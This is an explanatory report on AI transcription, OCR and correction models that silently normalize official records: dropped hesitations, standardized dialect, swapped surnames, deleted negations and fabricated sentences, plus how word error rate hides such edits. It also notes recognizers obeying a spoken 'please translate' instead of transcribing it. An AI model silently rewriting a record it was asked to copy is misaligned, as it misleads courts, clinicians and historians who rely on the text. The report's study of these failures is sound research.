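# Unrequested normalization when AI transcribes, translates or copies official records

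## What an unrequested edit to an official record is

Unrequested normalization happens when software is asked to reproduce a source and makes the wording more standard, fluent or probable without being told to. It can happen when the software transcribes speech, reads a scanned page, translates a statement or copies text. For example, it may remove a stammer or replace an unusual surname with a common one. Few people would mind this in an email, but in a court transcript the wording is itself the evidence. If "I'm not sure it was him" becomes "I'm sure it was him", the new sentence reads normally, so the reader has no reason to doubt it.

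Public bodies have begun to use software for parts of this work. According to Nick Smith's written answer *House of Commons* (2025), the reporters of Hansard, the official report of the UK Parliament, use speech recognition to support their transcription. In *Criminal Proceedings* (2026), the justice minister Sarah Sackman confirmed that the courts service for England and Wales was piloting AI transcription, including in criminal courts.

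### What a verbatim record is for

A verbatim record should keep every word as spoken or written, including errors, repetitions and hesitations. Courts need one chiefly because appeal judges normally read the transcript instead of hearing the witnesses again. The National Court Reporters Association warns in *Emerging Ethical and Legal Issues Related to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that without a proper record, an appellate court may have to rely on the best means available, including the appellant's own recollection. The association represents stenographers, whose work speech recognition threatens, and its white paper argues their case throughout. But the federal Court Reporters Act, summarized in the U.S. Courts' *Guide to Judiciary Policy* (2022), also requires a reporter or a sound-recording system to take down every court session verbatim.

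The transcript chapter of the U.S. Courts' *Guide to Judiciary Policy* (2020 version) requires transcribers to keep grammatical errors, misstatements, changes of thought and badly built sentences as the speaker uttered them. If a judge orders words struck, both the words and the order stay in the transcript. Transcribers may write "inaudible" only where transcription is impossible, and a named person signs a certificate at the end that the transcript is correct. The Michigan State Court Administrative Office's *Top Ten Things Judges and Attorneys Can Do for Accurate Transcript Production* (2023) tells judges and attorneys not to say anything they don't want in the transcript.

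Suppose a witness changes their answer mid-sentence and says, "He came in at nine, no, ten." A tidy transcript would read "He came in at ten", which is a better sentence and gives the time the witness settled on. But a lawyer who wants to cross-examine the witness on the time could not tell from the transcript that the witness first said nine.

Clinicians also use fillers, repetitions, cut-off words and self-corrections, which speech researchers call disfluencies, as diagnostic markers for neurological and speech disorders (Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger, 2026, *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*). In *What Counts as an Error?*, Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026) give the example of a two-second recording of a person who stutters, which one system transcribes as "and I got it" and another as "and i got i i got it". Someone dictating an article would want the short version, while a speech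 therapist looking for the words that set off the stutter needs the repetitions.

In an archive, an unrequested edit can change what a document proves. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, work on microfilmed papers from Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973–1985, a type of archive that investigators use to reconstruct state violence and identify victims. They argue that a transcription that silently corrects the source may be less useful to a historian than one with minor recognition errors. That seems right, because a reader who sees a garbled word knows to check the scan, but has no reason to check a word that has been corrected.

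### Strict verbatim, clean verbatim and edited records

A strict verbatim transcript keeps every "um", but a clean verbatim transcript leaves out fillers and false starts on purpose, under a stated rule, so a missing "um" is not always a defect. US federal courts use a mild form of clean verbatim. The same chapter that protects misstatements lets transcribers omit false starts, stutters and "uhms and ahs" for readability, unless the omission could change a statement's meaning. The transcriber therefore has to judge whether each hesitation affects the meaning, while a filter deletes every "um" without that check.

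Under *Clean Verbatim*, the style guide of a company that transcribes depositions (sworn testimony taken out of court), transcribers use full verbatim for the witness and clean verbatim for everyone else, including lawyers and investigators. For example, they delete "It looks like" when a lawyer begins a question with those words and then abandons them, but would keep the same false start from a witness.

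Parliamentary reports are openly edited. Hansard is by its own description a "substantially verbatim" report, with repetitions and obvious mistakes removed. Under Erskine May, the standard guide to UK parliamentary procedure, the editors may not cut anything that contributes to a speech's meaning or helps to illustrate its argument (quoted in Feldman 2025, *Unfit for Hansard?*). Under the Parliament of Australia's *Hansard Mission Statement*, editors may lightly clarify speeches made in the chambers but should generally keep committee witnesses' exact words, even when they are confusing and ungrammatical. The deposition company, which serves quite different readers, has also decided not to improve witnesses' words.

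Under the rules in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Practice* (2024), a member may authorize only technical, grammatical and typographical corrections to remarks made in debate. If the member changes the substance of a speech, the printers include both the delivered and revised versions, with the revision in distinctive type. The House also may not alter the record merely to show what someone should have said.

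Human editors working under such rules still misjudge cases. Feldman recounts that in 1966 the Chancellor of the Exchequer removed some words from Hansard that farmers might have taken as a slur, and the reporters accepted the change. The Speaker discussed it with the editor, decided that the reporters should have refused, and had the passage restored. He could do so because there was a known rule to judge the edit by, and everyone knew who had made it.

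An unrequested normalization is therefore an edit that no rule or instruction called for and that nothing on the page shows. Leaving out an "uh" is correct if a court ordered a clean verbatim transcript, but it is an unrequested normalization if the transcript was ordered as strict verbatim and the omission isn't marked. When an editor puts a doubtful reading in brackets, the edit is marked and the reader can check it.

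With some software, editing a speaker's words is an explicit choice, made through a setting or in the system's design. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, tested two commercial speech services, from Google and ElevenLabs, that write out fillers and false starts by default and offer a setting to remove them. *AgenticASR* (2026) describes a system designed to deliver the speaker's "final intended message", without repetitions or abandoned corrections. That is sensible for dictation, but in a federal courtroom it would delete the changes of thought that the transcript rules protect. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Hansard voice text conversion and review* describes a parliamentary system that replaces dialect words with "the correct ones" before human editors review the text.

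Most speech recognition systems don't let users choose between strict and clean verbatim. According to Wagner and colleagues, developers typically train them on a mixture of verbatim and cleaned transcripts without marking which is which, so the same hesitation may be transcribed in one place and omitted in another. A court that uses such a system gets an unstated mix of the two styles.

Mansoor and colleagues had one person read 106 prepared messages aloud, then compared the script with what the reader said. The two differed in 85 of the messages, by 4.2% of the words, even though the reader had a script to follow, which a witness under questioning does not. For most of their English results, the researchers scored systems against the script because that is what a dictation user wants on the screen, but a court would have to score them against what was said.

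### The systems involved

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns recorded speech into text. Many current systems choose each word based on both the audio and the words already transcribed. Some products add post-correction, a second step in which a language model edits the raw output, often without access to the audio. A transcript of several people also needs speaker labels, so the software has to work out who was talking.

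An AI scribe records a medical consultation, transcribes it and drafts a note from the transcript. It can change the wording when it transcribes the speech and again when it drafts the note. The clinician is supposed to read the draft and correct it before it enters the patient's file.

Optical character recognition (OCR), the older technology for scanned pages, turns an image of text into machine-readable text. Vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input, can do the same job when a user asks for a transcription. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a typing error. Given a page containing "prbolem", a vision-language model will often return "problem", whereas a traditional OCR program works character by character and has no language model to override the image. The overriding comes from what is usually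 called a language prior, a model's expectation of which words are likely before it takes the sound or image into account.

Translation models replace all of the original words, sometimes working from text produced by speech recognition. A faithful translation must therefore preserve what the speaker meant and how clearly they said it. A vague answer should stay vague, and a contradictory one should stay contradictory. Courts already depend on interpreters for this. Under the federal transcript rules, a reader is to assume that answers given through an interpreter were in a foreign language unless the transcript carries the note "(in English)". The transcript records the interpreter's wording as the witness's testimony, including any smoothing introduced during interpretation.

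### Types of edit

The examples below are invented. Each shows a change that a reader of the output alone would have little chance of noticing.

| Edit | Source | Output | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler removed | "I, uh, I locked the door." | "I locked the door." | The hesitation before the claim is gone |
| Grammar or dialect standardized | "He be at that house." | "He is at that house." | In African American English the original describes a habit; the output places him there now |
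| Typo corrected | A letter with "recieved" | "received" | A misspelling that might link two letters to one writer is gone |
| Rare word replaced by a common one | "Ms Thomsen signed it." | "Ms Thompson signed it." | A different person signed |
| Hedge or negation dropped | "I'm not sure it was him." | "I'm sure it was him." | Doubt becomes identification |
| Sentence fabricated | "I went home." (silence) | "I went home. I called the police." | The witness gains an action |
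| Words given to the wrong speaker | The lawyer says, "He was angry." | "He was angry," under the witness's name | A suggestion becomes testimony |

The size of an edit is a poor guide to the damage it does. Dropping "not" changes only one word but can reverse the meaning of a statement. A wrong speaker label changes no words, so a comparison of the words alone would show no errors. Removing a filler is usually harmless, which is presumably why the federal rule permits it but makes an exception.

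### Normalization, mishearing and fabrication

Mishearing, or misreading in the case of a page, is a failure to make out the signal, as when a door slams and "fifteen" becomes "fifty". Normalization changes the text toward more ordinary wording, and can happen even when the signal is clear. Fabrication is output text with no counterpart in the source, such as the phone call to the police in the table.

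Many sources use "hallucination" to mean fabrication, but not all define it the same way. Gardella and colleagues count any plausible text that has no visual evidence in the image, or that contradicts the image, as hallucination. Their definition includes invented words and some substitutions that this report treats as normalization. They class mistaking an "e" for a "c" on a degraded scan as a recognition error instead.

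The output alone often cannot show which of these occurred. If a transcript has "Thompson" where the speaker said "Thomsen", the recording may have been muffled, or the system may have favoured the more common name over a clear sound. Both may well have contributed, since many systems weigh sound and probability together. Mansoor and colleagues sorted the errors of eleven speech systems into levels such as recognition, formatting and language handling, but they caution that these levels describe what appears in the output and are "not a proven cause". For instance, if a word is missing from a commercial service's transcript, the component that detects speech may have dropped it before recognition began. One of their error types is a passage spoken in another language that comes out in English, which a reader who never heard the recording would take for the speaker's own words.

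Researchers get around the difficulty by making the source documents themselves. Lee and colleagues altered words in ordinary documents, rendered the pages so that they were fully legible, and checked whether the system's output contained the original words. If it does, the system has returned a word that was not at that spot on the page, which is much stronger evidence of rewriting than any error found in ordinary use. *Reading or Guessing?* (2026) applies the same logic to Ancient Greek editions. A faithful system copies even nonsense strings, while one that relies on learned language patterns changes them into real words. A court clerk with a single disputed transcript has no such control. If there is a recording, the clerk can use it to establish that the text is wrong, but usually not why.

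Whoever has to prevent the next error needs to know why this one happened, even if the reason hardly matters to the person misquoted. A better microphone or a sharper scan helps with mishearing or misreading but may do little about normalization. Gardella and colleagues found that the image was clearly legible for most of the altered names and phrases they examined.

### Why medical notes need a different test

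A medical note is a summary, so much of what an AI scribe leaves out should be left out, such as small talk and repeated descriptions of the same symptom. Some rewording is requested too, such as writing "dyspnoea on exertion" when a patient says, "I can't catch my breath on the stairs". A word-by-word comparison with the recording would count these changes as errors, even in a good note.

A reviewer can check whether the consultation supports each statement in the note, and whether the note omits anything that could change the diagnosis or treatment. The note must also preserve the speaker's degree of certainty. "I might have reacted to penicillin once" should not become "allergic to penicillin", even though the second looks more like a medical note. Deciding which omissions matter takes clinical knowledge, and two competent reviewers may disagree about them, though they would agree on whether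 a transcript contains the word "not".

Parts of a note still call for exact copying, including drug names, doses and anything quoted as the patient's own words. If the clinic keeps the transcript as a record of what the patient said, the ordinary verbatim standard applies to it, even if the note summarizes freely.

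## Why language models change unusual wording

Recordings and scans are seldom clear enough to identify every word. A mumbled surname may fit several spellings, and a blot may hide half a letter. Transcription software therefore has to combine the signal with some expectation of what people usually say or write. Information theorists describe this with the noisy-channel model, in which a text picks up noise as it passes through speech or handwriting, and the software has to infer the original from the noisy version.

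### Weighing the signal against the prior

By Bayes' rule, the most probable text is the one that maximizes this product:

P(source signal | text) × P(text)

The first term, the likelihood, is the probability of getting this sound or image if the text is right. The second, P(text), is the language prior.

Suppose a doctor dictates "Cerebyx", the brand name of a seizure drug, and a noise blurs the middle of the word. "Celebrex", a much more common arthritis drug, sounds similar. (The numbers here are invented.) If the blurred sound is 20 times as likely to come from "Cerebyx" as from "Celebrex", the audio favours the rare name 20 to 1. If the prior favours the common name 100 to 1, the odds for "Celebrex" are

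1/20 × 100/1 = 5/1

The common name is still five times as likely, although the audio clearly favored "Cerebyx". "Cerebyx" would have been the more likely name only if the audio had favored it by more than 100 to 1.

If the prior is accurate, this is a sensible choice, and the system will be right five times out of six. But if doctors in a hospital say "Celebrex" 100 times for every "Cerebyx", and the audio never favours the rare name by more than 20 to 1, the system will write "Celebrex" every time. Its error rate will be below 1%, but it will be wrong whenever anyone says "Cerebyx". It would do far worse on a neurology ward, where doctors might name the two drugs equally often, because its prior comes from the training text rather than from what doctors say on that ward.

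The transcript shows only the more probable name, not the one-in-six chance that the other name was right. A hospital that considers a missed "Cerebyx" more than five times as harmful as the opposite mistake should prefer the rare name even at these odds. The formula can't reflect that preference because it counts all wrong texts equally.

Some recognizers carry out this weighing explicitly. Peyghan, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement*, describe a method called shallow fusion, which scores each possible next word with two models. Apart from a term that controls length, the score is

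log P(word | sound, words so far) + λ log P(word | words so far)

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, and λ sets the weight of the separate language model. If the first term reflected only the sound, setting λ to 0.5 would reduce the prior odds in the example from 100:1 to 10:1, and "Cerebyx" would win 2:1.

Many current systems have no such setting for their main prior, because a single network learns sounds and word patterns together. It therefore contains an internal language model even if nobody adds a separate one. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) introduced OpenAI's Whisper in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* and called the part that writes the text "an audio-conditional language model". For a system like this, the formula describes what good guessing requires, but the network doesn't calculate the two terms separately.

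### Rare names, dialect and slips of the tongue

Models transcribe wording with a low prior probability correctly only when the audio is unusually clear, so errors should be most common in rare names, dialect constructions and slips of the tongue. These are also the most important words to preserve in a record, because a reader who could fill in a missing "the" could not guess a missing surname such as "Thomsen".

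Experimental evidence suggests that speech recognizers rely on word sequences. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) cites a 2026 comparison of three systems with human listeners. The systems beat the listeners on coherent sentences but only matched them when the experimenters scrambled the surrounding words.

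According to *Context Biasing for Pronunciation-Orthography Mismatch in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), most errors on names, acronyms and specialist terms are substitutions, but these don't always replace unusual wording with common wording. In one of the paper's examples, the system transcribed the same word as "Lodea" in one sentence and "Latia" in the next, neither of which is an ordinary English word.

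Speech recognition systems may also normalize dialect. Speakers of African American English can leave out "is" or "are", as in "She happy". Mojarad and Tang tested five systems on utterances with and without the verb. Word error rate, the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the length of the correct transcript, was 9.7 to 13.6 percentage points higher when speakers left the verb out. A strong prior for standard wording could explain this if it led the systems to insert the missing verb, since one added word in an eight-word sentence raises the error rate by 12.5 points. But Mojarad and Tang did not check whether the systems inserted the verb, so this remains a hypothesis. They also review an earlier study that attributed the racial gap in recognition mainly to how systems model sounds, because the gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases.

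*Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) argues more broadly that language priors pull all speech toward dominant patterns, but does not test this with an experiment.

Kim (2026), in *UMAI*, examined how Qwen3-ASR, an open speech recognizer, ranks candidates for the next word when speakers make slips of the tongue. When a speaker repeated a word, the audio raised the repetition from thirteenth place to second, but the next new word stayed first and the transcript omitted the repetition. The recognizer also completed cut-off words, for example as "probably" or "paper". If a witness started to say "probably" and stopped, the transcript would therefore include a hedge the witness had abandoned.

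### Silence and noise

During silence, the audio gives almost no information about which words are right, so the likelihood is roughly the same for every text and the output depends on the prior alone. Since each word also depends on the words already written, a wrong start can lead to a fluent but wrong sentence. Radford and colleagues trained Whisper to use the preceding transcript, hoping this would help it "to resolve ambiguous audio". It probably does, but the same context also makes some continuation likely when nobody is speaking.

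The correct transcript of audio without speech is empty. Whisper's training included a marker for segments without speech, but Radford and colleagues found that the marker's probability alone did not identify them reliably. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later version of Whisper produced text for 40.3% of 301,317 clips that contained no speech. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up about 35% of these outputs. The researchers attribute such phrases to training on video transcripts. This fits the idea that, when there is no speech to transcribe, the system produces text that its training made likely. Cutting the same sound to a different length often changed the words, so the sound itself seems to have had little influence on them.

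In *CrisperWhisper*, Wagner, Thallinger and Zusag (2024) tried to remove this behaviour by retraining Whisper with clips of pure noise and empty transcripts as 1% of the examples. They then tested it on recordings that had made the original system fabricate text, all of people with aphasia, a language disorder. The new version produced no harmful fabrications, though it got stuck repeating itself on ten recordings. The team also changed several other things, so the result supports the explanation but doesn't show that the noise clips caused the improvement.

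### What cleaned captions teach

Whisper's tendency to drop fillers probably has a different cause, which doesn't require the prior to outweigh the audio. Radford and colleagues trained the system on 680,000 hours of internet audio and the transcripts that came with it, "without any significant standardization". People who write captions usually leave out "um", and a model trained on enough of these pairs learns to match that sound to no text. In the formula, this affects the likelihood, which becomes high for a clean sentence even when the speaker hesitates, so a weaker prior would not bring the "um" back.

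Two of the team's other decisions may have hidden or strengthened this tendency. Before scoring a transcript, they deleted "uh", "um" and four similar sounds from both the output and the reference, so a system that omitted these sounds was not penalized. They also filtered out machine-made transcripts, using signs such as missing commas or text entirely in capitals, which presumably left a more polished set of captions.

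Researchers have tested the influence of training transcripts more directly than the other causes. During development, Whisper often inserted plausible but wrong names for speakers, because many of its training captions named the person talking. It stopped doing this after Radford and colleagues briefly retrained it on captions without speaker names. Wagner and colleagues (2024) retrained a model on transcripts that kept fillers, and its word error rate on recorded meetings fell from 16.82% to 9.72%. Some of that gain may come from training on other meetings in the same collection.

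*Acoustically Precise Hesitation Tagging Is Essential for End-to-End Verbatim Transcription Systems* (2025) comes closer to a controlled test. It compares versions of one Whisper model retrained on the same training set, transcribed in three different ways, and attributes the success of one scheme to its precise labelling of hesitations. Another AI model, Google's Gemini, produced those labels because human annotation at that level of detail was too expensive.

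Kim's results suggest that a system can drop fillers even when it has detected them. Qwen3-ASR transcribed only 6.6% of the "uh"s and "um"s in a set of meetings. Yet in a sample from other meetings, the filler usually ranked second or third among the system's candidates, just behind the word spoken after it. Training on cleaned transcripts would produce this pattern, but Kim did not examine the training data.

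### Tuning for helpful answers

Developers tune chat models to give answers that people rate highly, and people tend to like correct spelling and complete sentences. A model with this tuning might therefore tidy a witness's grammar as it would tidy a user's email. This explanation is plausible but still conjecture.

The nearest evidence comes from models that respond to a transcript as if it were a request. In *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification*, Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) simply told general-purpose language models to correct speech recognition output. A model responded to "where is the nist hotel" by apologizing that it could not answer. In another case, a model changed "it must remember be one or the other" to "It must be remembered to be one or the other", which is smoother but no closer to anything the speaker is known to have said.

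*Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (Kuang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that speech recognizers built on language models sometimes obeyed a spoken "please translate" instead of transcribing it. One of the four systems tested was a base model, without chat tuning, and it also failed on spoken instructions, so chat tuning can't be the whole cause. Researchers could test its contribution by giving one model the same sources before and after tuning and counting the edits, but none of these studies did so.

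### Why removing the prior has a cost

The prior that damages unusual wording also corrects recognition errors. If the doctor says "Celebrex" and noise makes it sound like "Cerebyx", the prior restores the right name. With the frequencies assumed above, doctors say the common name far more often, so the prior has many more chances to correct a name than to damage one. Someone who wants an accurate transcript overall has good reason to keep it.

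Kuang and colleagues made Qwen3-ASR choose each piece of text solely by its fit with the sound, and the word error rate on ordinary speech rose by more than 600 percentage points. (The rate can exceed 100% because a system can insert any number of extra words.) They improvised the acoustic score by reusing part of the language model, so a purpose-built acoustic model would raise the error rate by less. When they used the same score only to decide between close candidates, the error rate on ordinary English speech rose by 0.002 points.

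The systems in Mojarad and Tang's study show a similar trade-off. On their recordings, the larger version of wav2vec 2.0, run without a separate language model, had a word error rate of 42.1%, compared with 28.5% for a small version of Whisper. From an informal look at the output, they suggest that wav2vec 2.0 often wrote "tes" for "test" and "dat" for "that", as the speakers had pronounced them. Whisper made fewer errors in total, but a dropped "is" or "are" raised its error rate by the largest proportion. The systems also differ in training data, so the prior may not explain all of this. Radford and colleagues leave open how much of Whisper's accuracy comes from its language side.

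Engineers can also estimate the prior of a system's internal language model and subtract it from the score. According to research that Peyghan and colleagues review, this can worsen recognition of general speech, especially when the internal language model is good.

### Correcting a transcript without the recording

A post-correction model that receives only the draft transcript has lost most of the evidence in the recording. Suppose two recordings both produce the draft "Cerebyx", one from clear speech and one from a misheard "Celebrex". If the surrounding words are also the same, the model has no basis for treating the drafts differently, so a rule that corrects the misheard word will also change the correct one. The draft is still some evidence of what the speaker said, but the model does not know how strong that evidence is and can judge the word's plausibility only from its prior expectations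 about which words are likely.

A corrector can recover a little of the missing evidence by considering which words sound alike. Fang and colleagues had a model locate a suspicious word, work out its pronunciation, list similar-sounding candidates and choose one. The model changed "bread a new generation of bakers" to "breed", which is almost certainly right, but it would have made the same change if the speaker had slipped and said "bread". At best, this procedure and further checks reduced errors by 9% to 21%, depending on the test set.

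In *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition*, Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained a text-only corrector on speech from people with Parkinson's disease. It cut the word error rate from 15.64% to 4.69% on material that many participants had read aloud, but raised it from 10.83% to 20.01% on a separate collection of impaired speech. The corrector had probably seen many of the shared sentences in training, in which case the wording it expected was usually the correct wording.

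In one case the recognizer had correctly written "teased", with a confidence of 0.99, but the corrector changed it to "asked". Hernandez and colleagues suggest this may be because forms of "ask" appeared 424 times in the training data and forms of "tease" only 7 times. When they trained a version that also received the recognizer's confidence in each word, it kept "teased", and the error rate on the second collection fell to 10.58%, slightly below that of the uncorrected transcripts.

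## How fidelity to the source is measured

When the corrector described above changed "teased" to "asked", it added one error to the transcript by the usual measure, the same as if it had dropped an "um". Most published accuracy figures for transcription software use this measure, so anyone choosing a system for a court or clinic needs to know what it counts.

### Word error rate

To calculate the word error rate (WER), a program finds the smallest number of one-word changes that would turn the output into a reference transcript, which people have usually prepared or checked by listening to the recording. If the changes consist of S substitutions, D deletions and I insertions, and the reference has N words, then

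WER = (S + D + I) / N

Character error rate (CER) applies the same formula to characters, which suits languages such as Chinese and Thai that don't put spaces between words.

Suppose a witness says, "Um, I did not sign it", which is six words. One system omits the hesitation and writes "I did not sign it". Another omits "not" and writes "Um, I did sign it", which turns a denial into an admission. Both transcripts have a word error rate (WER) of 1/6, or 16.7%, because each leaves out one word.

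CER differs only slightly between the two omissions. Counting spaces, "um" takes up 3 of the 20 characters (15%) and "not" takes up 4 (20%). If the witness had begun with "Well" instead, the harmless omission would have had the higher CER. *asr_eval* (2026), which describes a set of scoring tools, adds that CER understates errors in word endings because they involve only one or two characters. "He threatens me" and "he threatened me" differ by two characters but describe different events.

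### What the reference contains

Word error rate (WER) measures distance from a reference transcript, so it counts tidying as an error only if the reference is verbatim. Wagner and colleagues compared verbatim and cleaned transcripts of the same recordings. The two versions contained the same content words, but the WER between them was 3.7% for a collection of TED talks and 12.1% for a collection of meetings. Whisper's WER on the talks was 5.7% or 7.3%, depending only on which version they used as the reference.

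They suggest splitting word error rate (WER) into two parts. The content loss rate is the share of words in the cleaned reference that are missing from the output, and they attribute the rest to style. On the meetings, style made up about 60% of Whisper's WER. That is reassuring for someone who wants readable minutes, but the style part includes missing hesitations and repetitions, which are errors in a strict verbatim record. It also includes all insertions, so a sentence the system made up would count as a difference of style.

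Some reference transcripts contain errors. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński et al., 2026) used recordings of companies' earnings calls that came with transcripts, and its annotators reported errors in these so often that an arbitrator rechecked every one. Other references omit hesitations by design. *mu-bench* (Li and Ray, 2026) tested commercial speech services on calls to a banking agent, and its annotators wrote clean verbatim references, so the results can't show whether a service would preserve a witness's hesitations.

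### Normalization before scoring

Researchers usually normalize both texts before comparing them, so that "OK" and "okay" don't count as different words. Unlike an AI's unrequested edits, this normalization is deliberate and follows published rules, but it can hide those edits. According to Li and Ray, the rules that Radford and colleagues wrote for Whisper are the de facto standard.

The English rules delete "um" and similar sounds, along with anything in brackets or parentheses. They also expand contractions, strip accents from letters, write numbers as digits and change British spellings to American ones. Radford and colleagues wanted to separate "innocuous differences in wording" from real mistakes, and they call the result an imperfect solution.

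Suppose a witness says, "Um, I was gonna tell Inés", and the system writes, "I was going to tell Ines." Before normalization, the output has four errors against a six-word reference, a WER of 67%: one for the missing "um", two for changing "gonna" to "going to" and one for the name. After normalization the two texts are identical and the WER is zero, although the system has removed a hesitation, standardized the witness's speech and misspelled a name.

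A careful transcriber who can't make out three words writes "[inaudible]" to warn the reader. The scoring program deletes text in brackets, so the transcript gets the same score as one that leaves the words out without marking the gap.

Ignoring fillers is reasonable in some tests. *AfriSwitch* (2026), a benchmark of African speech that mixes languages, removes them because human annotators and speech systems both write them inconsistently. Scoring them would measure the annotators' conventions instead of the system's recognition accuracy. But the benchmark's list of fillers includes "uhhuh" and "mmhmm", which in testimony can be the whole answer to a question. If the reference answer were "uhhuh" and the system wrote nothing, both texts would be empty after normalization and the system would lose no marks.

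Too little normalization can make correct transcripts score as wrong. *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (2026) gives examples of apparently perfect transcripts with high word error rates because the scoring program failed to reconcile two ways of writing the same thing. In Li and Ray's test, only 20.5% of outputs matched the reference exactly as written. Whisper's rules reconciled about 23% of the others, so Li and Ray had a language model rewrite each output in the reference's format, which reconciled 49%. The model had access to the reference, and it rewrote 12 of 263 serious errors into the correct text, which hid them from the scoring.

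*asr_eval* describes a more transparent method, in which annotators list every acceptable version of a phrase and mark some words as optional. It acknowledges that if fillers are optional, the score can't penalize a system for wrongly inserting one or for removing a meaningful one.

### Separating repairs from damage

Even a WER calculated on raw text against a strict reference is a single total. If a correction step repairs ten words and ruins eight others, the WER improves slightly and doesn't show the eight ruined words separately. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) shows how to count them.

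Call a reference word wrong if the transcript has substituted or deleted it. If E is the number of wrong words, then E = S + D and WER = (E + I)/N. A correction step can change the status of a reference word in two ways. It can repair a wrong word or damage a right one, so

E after = E before − repaired + damaged

Putting this into the formula for WER gives

WER before − WER after = repaired/N − damaged/N + (I before − I after)/N

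The improvement in word error rate (WER) is the number of words repaired, minus the number damaged, plus the number of insertions removed, all divided by the length of the reference. For example, suppose the transcript of a 200-word statement has 12 wrong words and 3 insertions, a WER of 7.5%. A corrector repairs 8 words, damages 5 and removes 2 insertions. This leaves 9 wrong words and 1 insertion, so the WER falls to 5% even though the corrector has introduced five errors into words that were right.

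The equation only counts errors, so it holds for any fixed alignment of the texts, but it doesn't change when the corrector replaces one wrong word with another. In one of the team's examples, a recognizer transcribed the antifungal drug "oxiconazole" as "oxyconosol", and the corrector changed this to "oxycontin". A reader might have queried "oxyconosol", but would be less likely to question "oxycontin" because it is the name of an opioid.

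Kudryavtsev and colleagues also report the break-rate, the share of error-free inputs that have at least one error after correction. They used both measures to find out what changes when a corrector has access to the recording.

Their main corrector was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that accepts audio. They tested it under five conditions. In two, it corrected its own first draft, once without the audio and once with it. In two more, it corrected the output of a separate speech recognizer, again without and with the audio. In the fifth, a control, it transcribed the audio a second time without seeing any earlier text.

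The recordings came from three collections: 2,260 utterances of synthetic Russian speech on scientific subjects, 270 from Russian audiobooks and 284 from English medical dictation. These counts exclude items with missing outputs.

| Text to correct | Audio | Synthetic Russian | Russian audiobooks | English medical dictation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own draft | No | 31.9% | 16.3% | 12.8% |
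| Model's own draft | Yes | 2.6% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| Recognizer's output | No | 18.1% | 4.0% | 13.8% |
| Recognizer's output | Yes | 2.6% | 3.0% | 6.9% |

The model introduced errors into 13–32% of its own error-free drafts when it corrected them without the audio, and into 1–3% when it had the audio. In one medical example, the text-only corrector changed the correct phrase "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing", which is just as fluent but describes a different symptom. With the audio, the model left the phrase unchanged.

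WER would not have shown this on the two collections of human speech. Text-only correction of the drafts appeared to lower WER by 0.38 points on the audiobooks and 0.88 on the dictation, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance. A hospital that looked only at those figures would have concluded that the correction was harmless or slightly helpful.

On the synthetic speech, the word error rate (WER) rose by 2.78 points. The output also contained 66.1% of the scientific terms that the collection's makers had marked, compared with 69.0% in the drafts. The character error rate (CER) almost quadrupled while WER roughly doubled, which suggests that the model was replacing whole words instead of fixing their spelling.

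Whether the audio increased repairs depended on where the text came from. When the model corrected its own draft, access to the audio reduced damage on all three collections but also slightly reduced repairs. The text-only corrector, for example, changed the misheard drug name "forxa" to the correct "forxiga", presumably from general knowledge, but the version with audio left the error. When the model corrected the recognizer's output, access to the audio increased repairs and reduced damage. In one case, the model with audio changed "see you soon" to "seizure", the word the speaker had said.

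Kudryavtsev and colleagues hypothesize that having a model listen to the audio again adds little when it produced the draft from that same audio, whereas another system's output gives it something new to compare.

In the medical results, the text-only corrector removed about a quarter of the inserted words from the drafts, while the version with audio removed almost none, which cancelled its advantage in WER. But 77 of the 182 inserted words in the drafts were halves of compounds such as "post operative", which the reference spells as one word. The version with audio also transcribed hesitations from the recording, which raised the number of "uh"s from 6 to 14. The scoring counted these additions as errors, though they would be improvements in a strict verbatim transcript.

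One weakness of the comparison is that the instructions changed along with the audio, because the model has to be told when there is no recording. The model working on its own draft without audio was told to leave doubtful passages alone, while the model with audio was told to transcribe more carefully. Since the text-only instructions were stricter, the difference in prompts probably doesn't explain the extra damage. It may explain part of the difference in repairs, because the prompt for correcting the recognizer's output without audio ruled out some edits that the audio version encouraged.

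The audiobooks and the dictation also contained few error-free inputs, and the researchers give no margins of error for the break-rates. Some breaks are only spelling changes. For example, a corrector that turned "10mg" into "10 mg" would be counted as having broken the transcript.

The pattern may not extend to other models. Without audio, Voxtral, an open model from Mistral, rarely edited its own drafts and improved only 1.5–3.8% of those with errors, compared with 24–28% for Gemini. Giving Voxtral the audio reduced damage on medical dictation but increased damage in three of the other four comparisons. Access to the recording evidently does not stop every model from rewriting correct text. GPT Audio, an OpenAI model, had the audio when it corrected the recognizer's output and still made two of the three collections worse by more than eight points, with break-rates of 21.3% and 31.4%.

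### Exact match and rewrite rate

Exact match is the strictest score: it counts a copy as correct only if every character is the same. It suits text copied from a file, where the source is available and has only one correct form. In *Extracting Arguments, Not Just Classifying Them*, Elguendouze, Hain and colleagues (2026) trained three older open models to reproduce essays and debates word for word while adding tags around claims and premises. On the essays, the models preserved 99.8%, 99.1% and 92.1% of the text exactly. At the highest of these rates, a 10,000-word deposition would contain about 23 altered words. Without the training, the same models preserved between 3% and 60%, depending on the text and the prompt.

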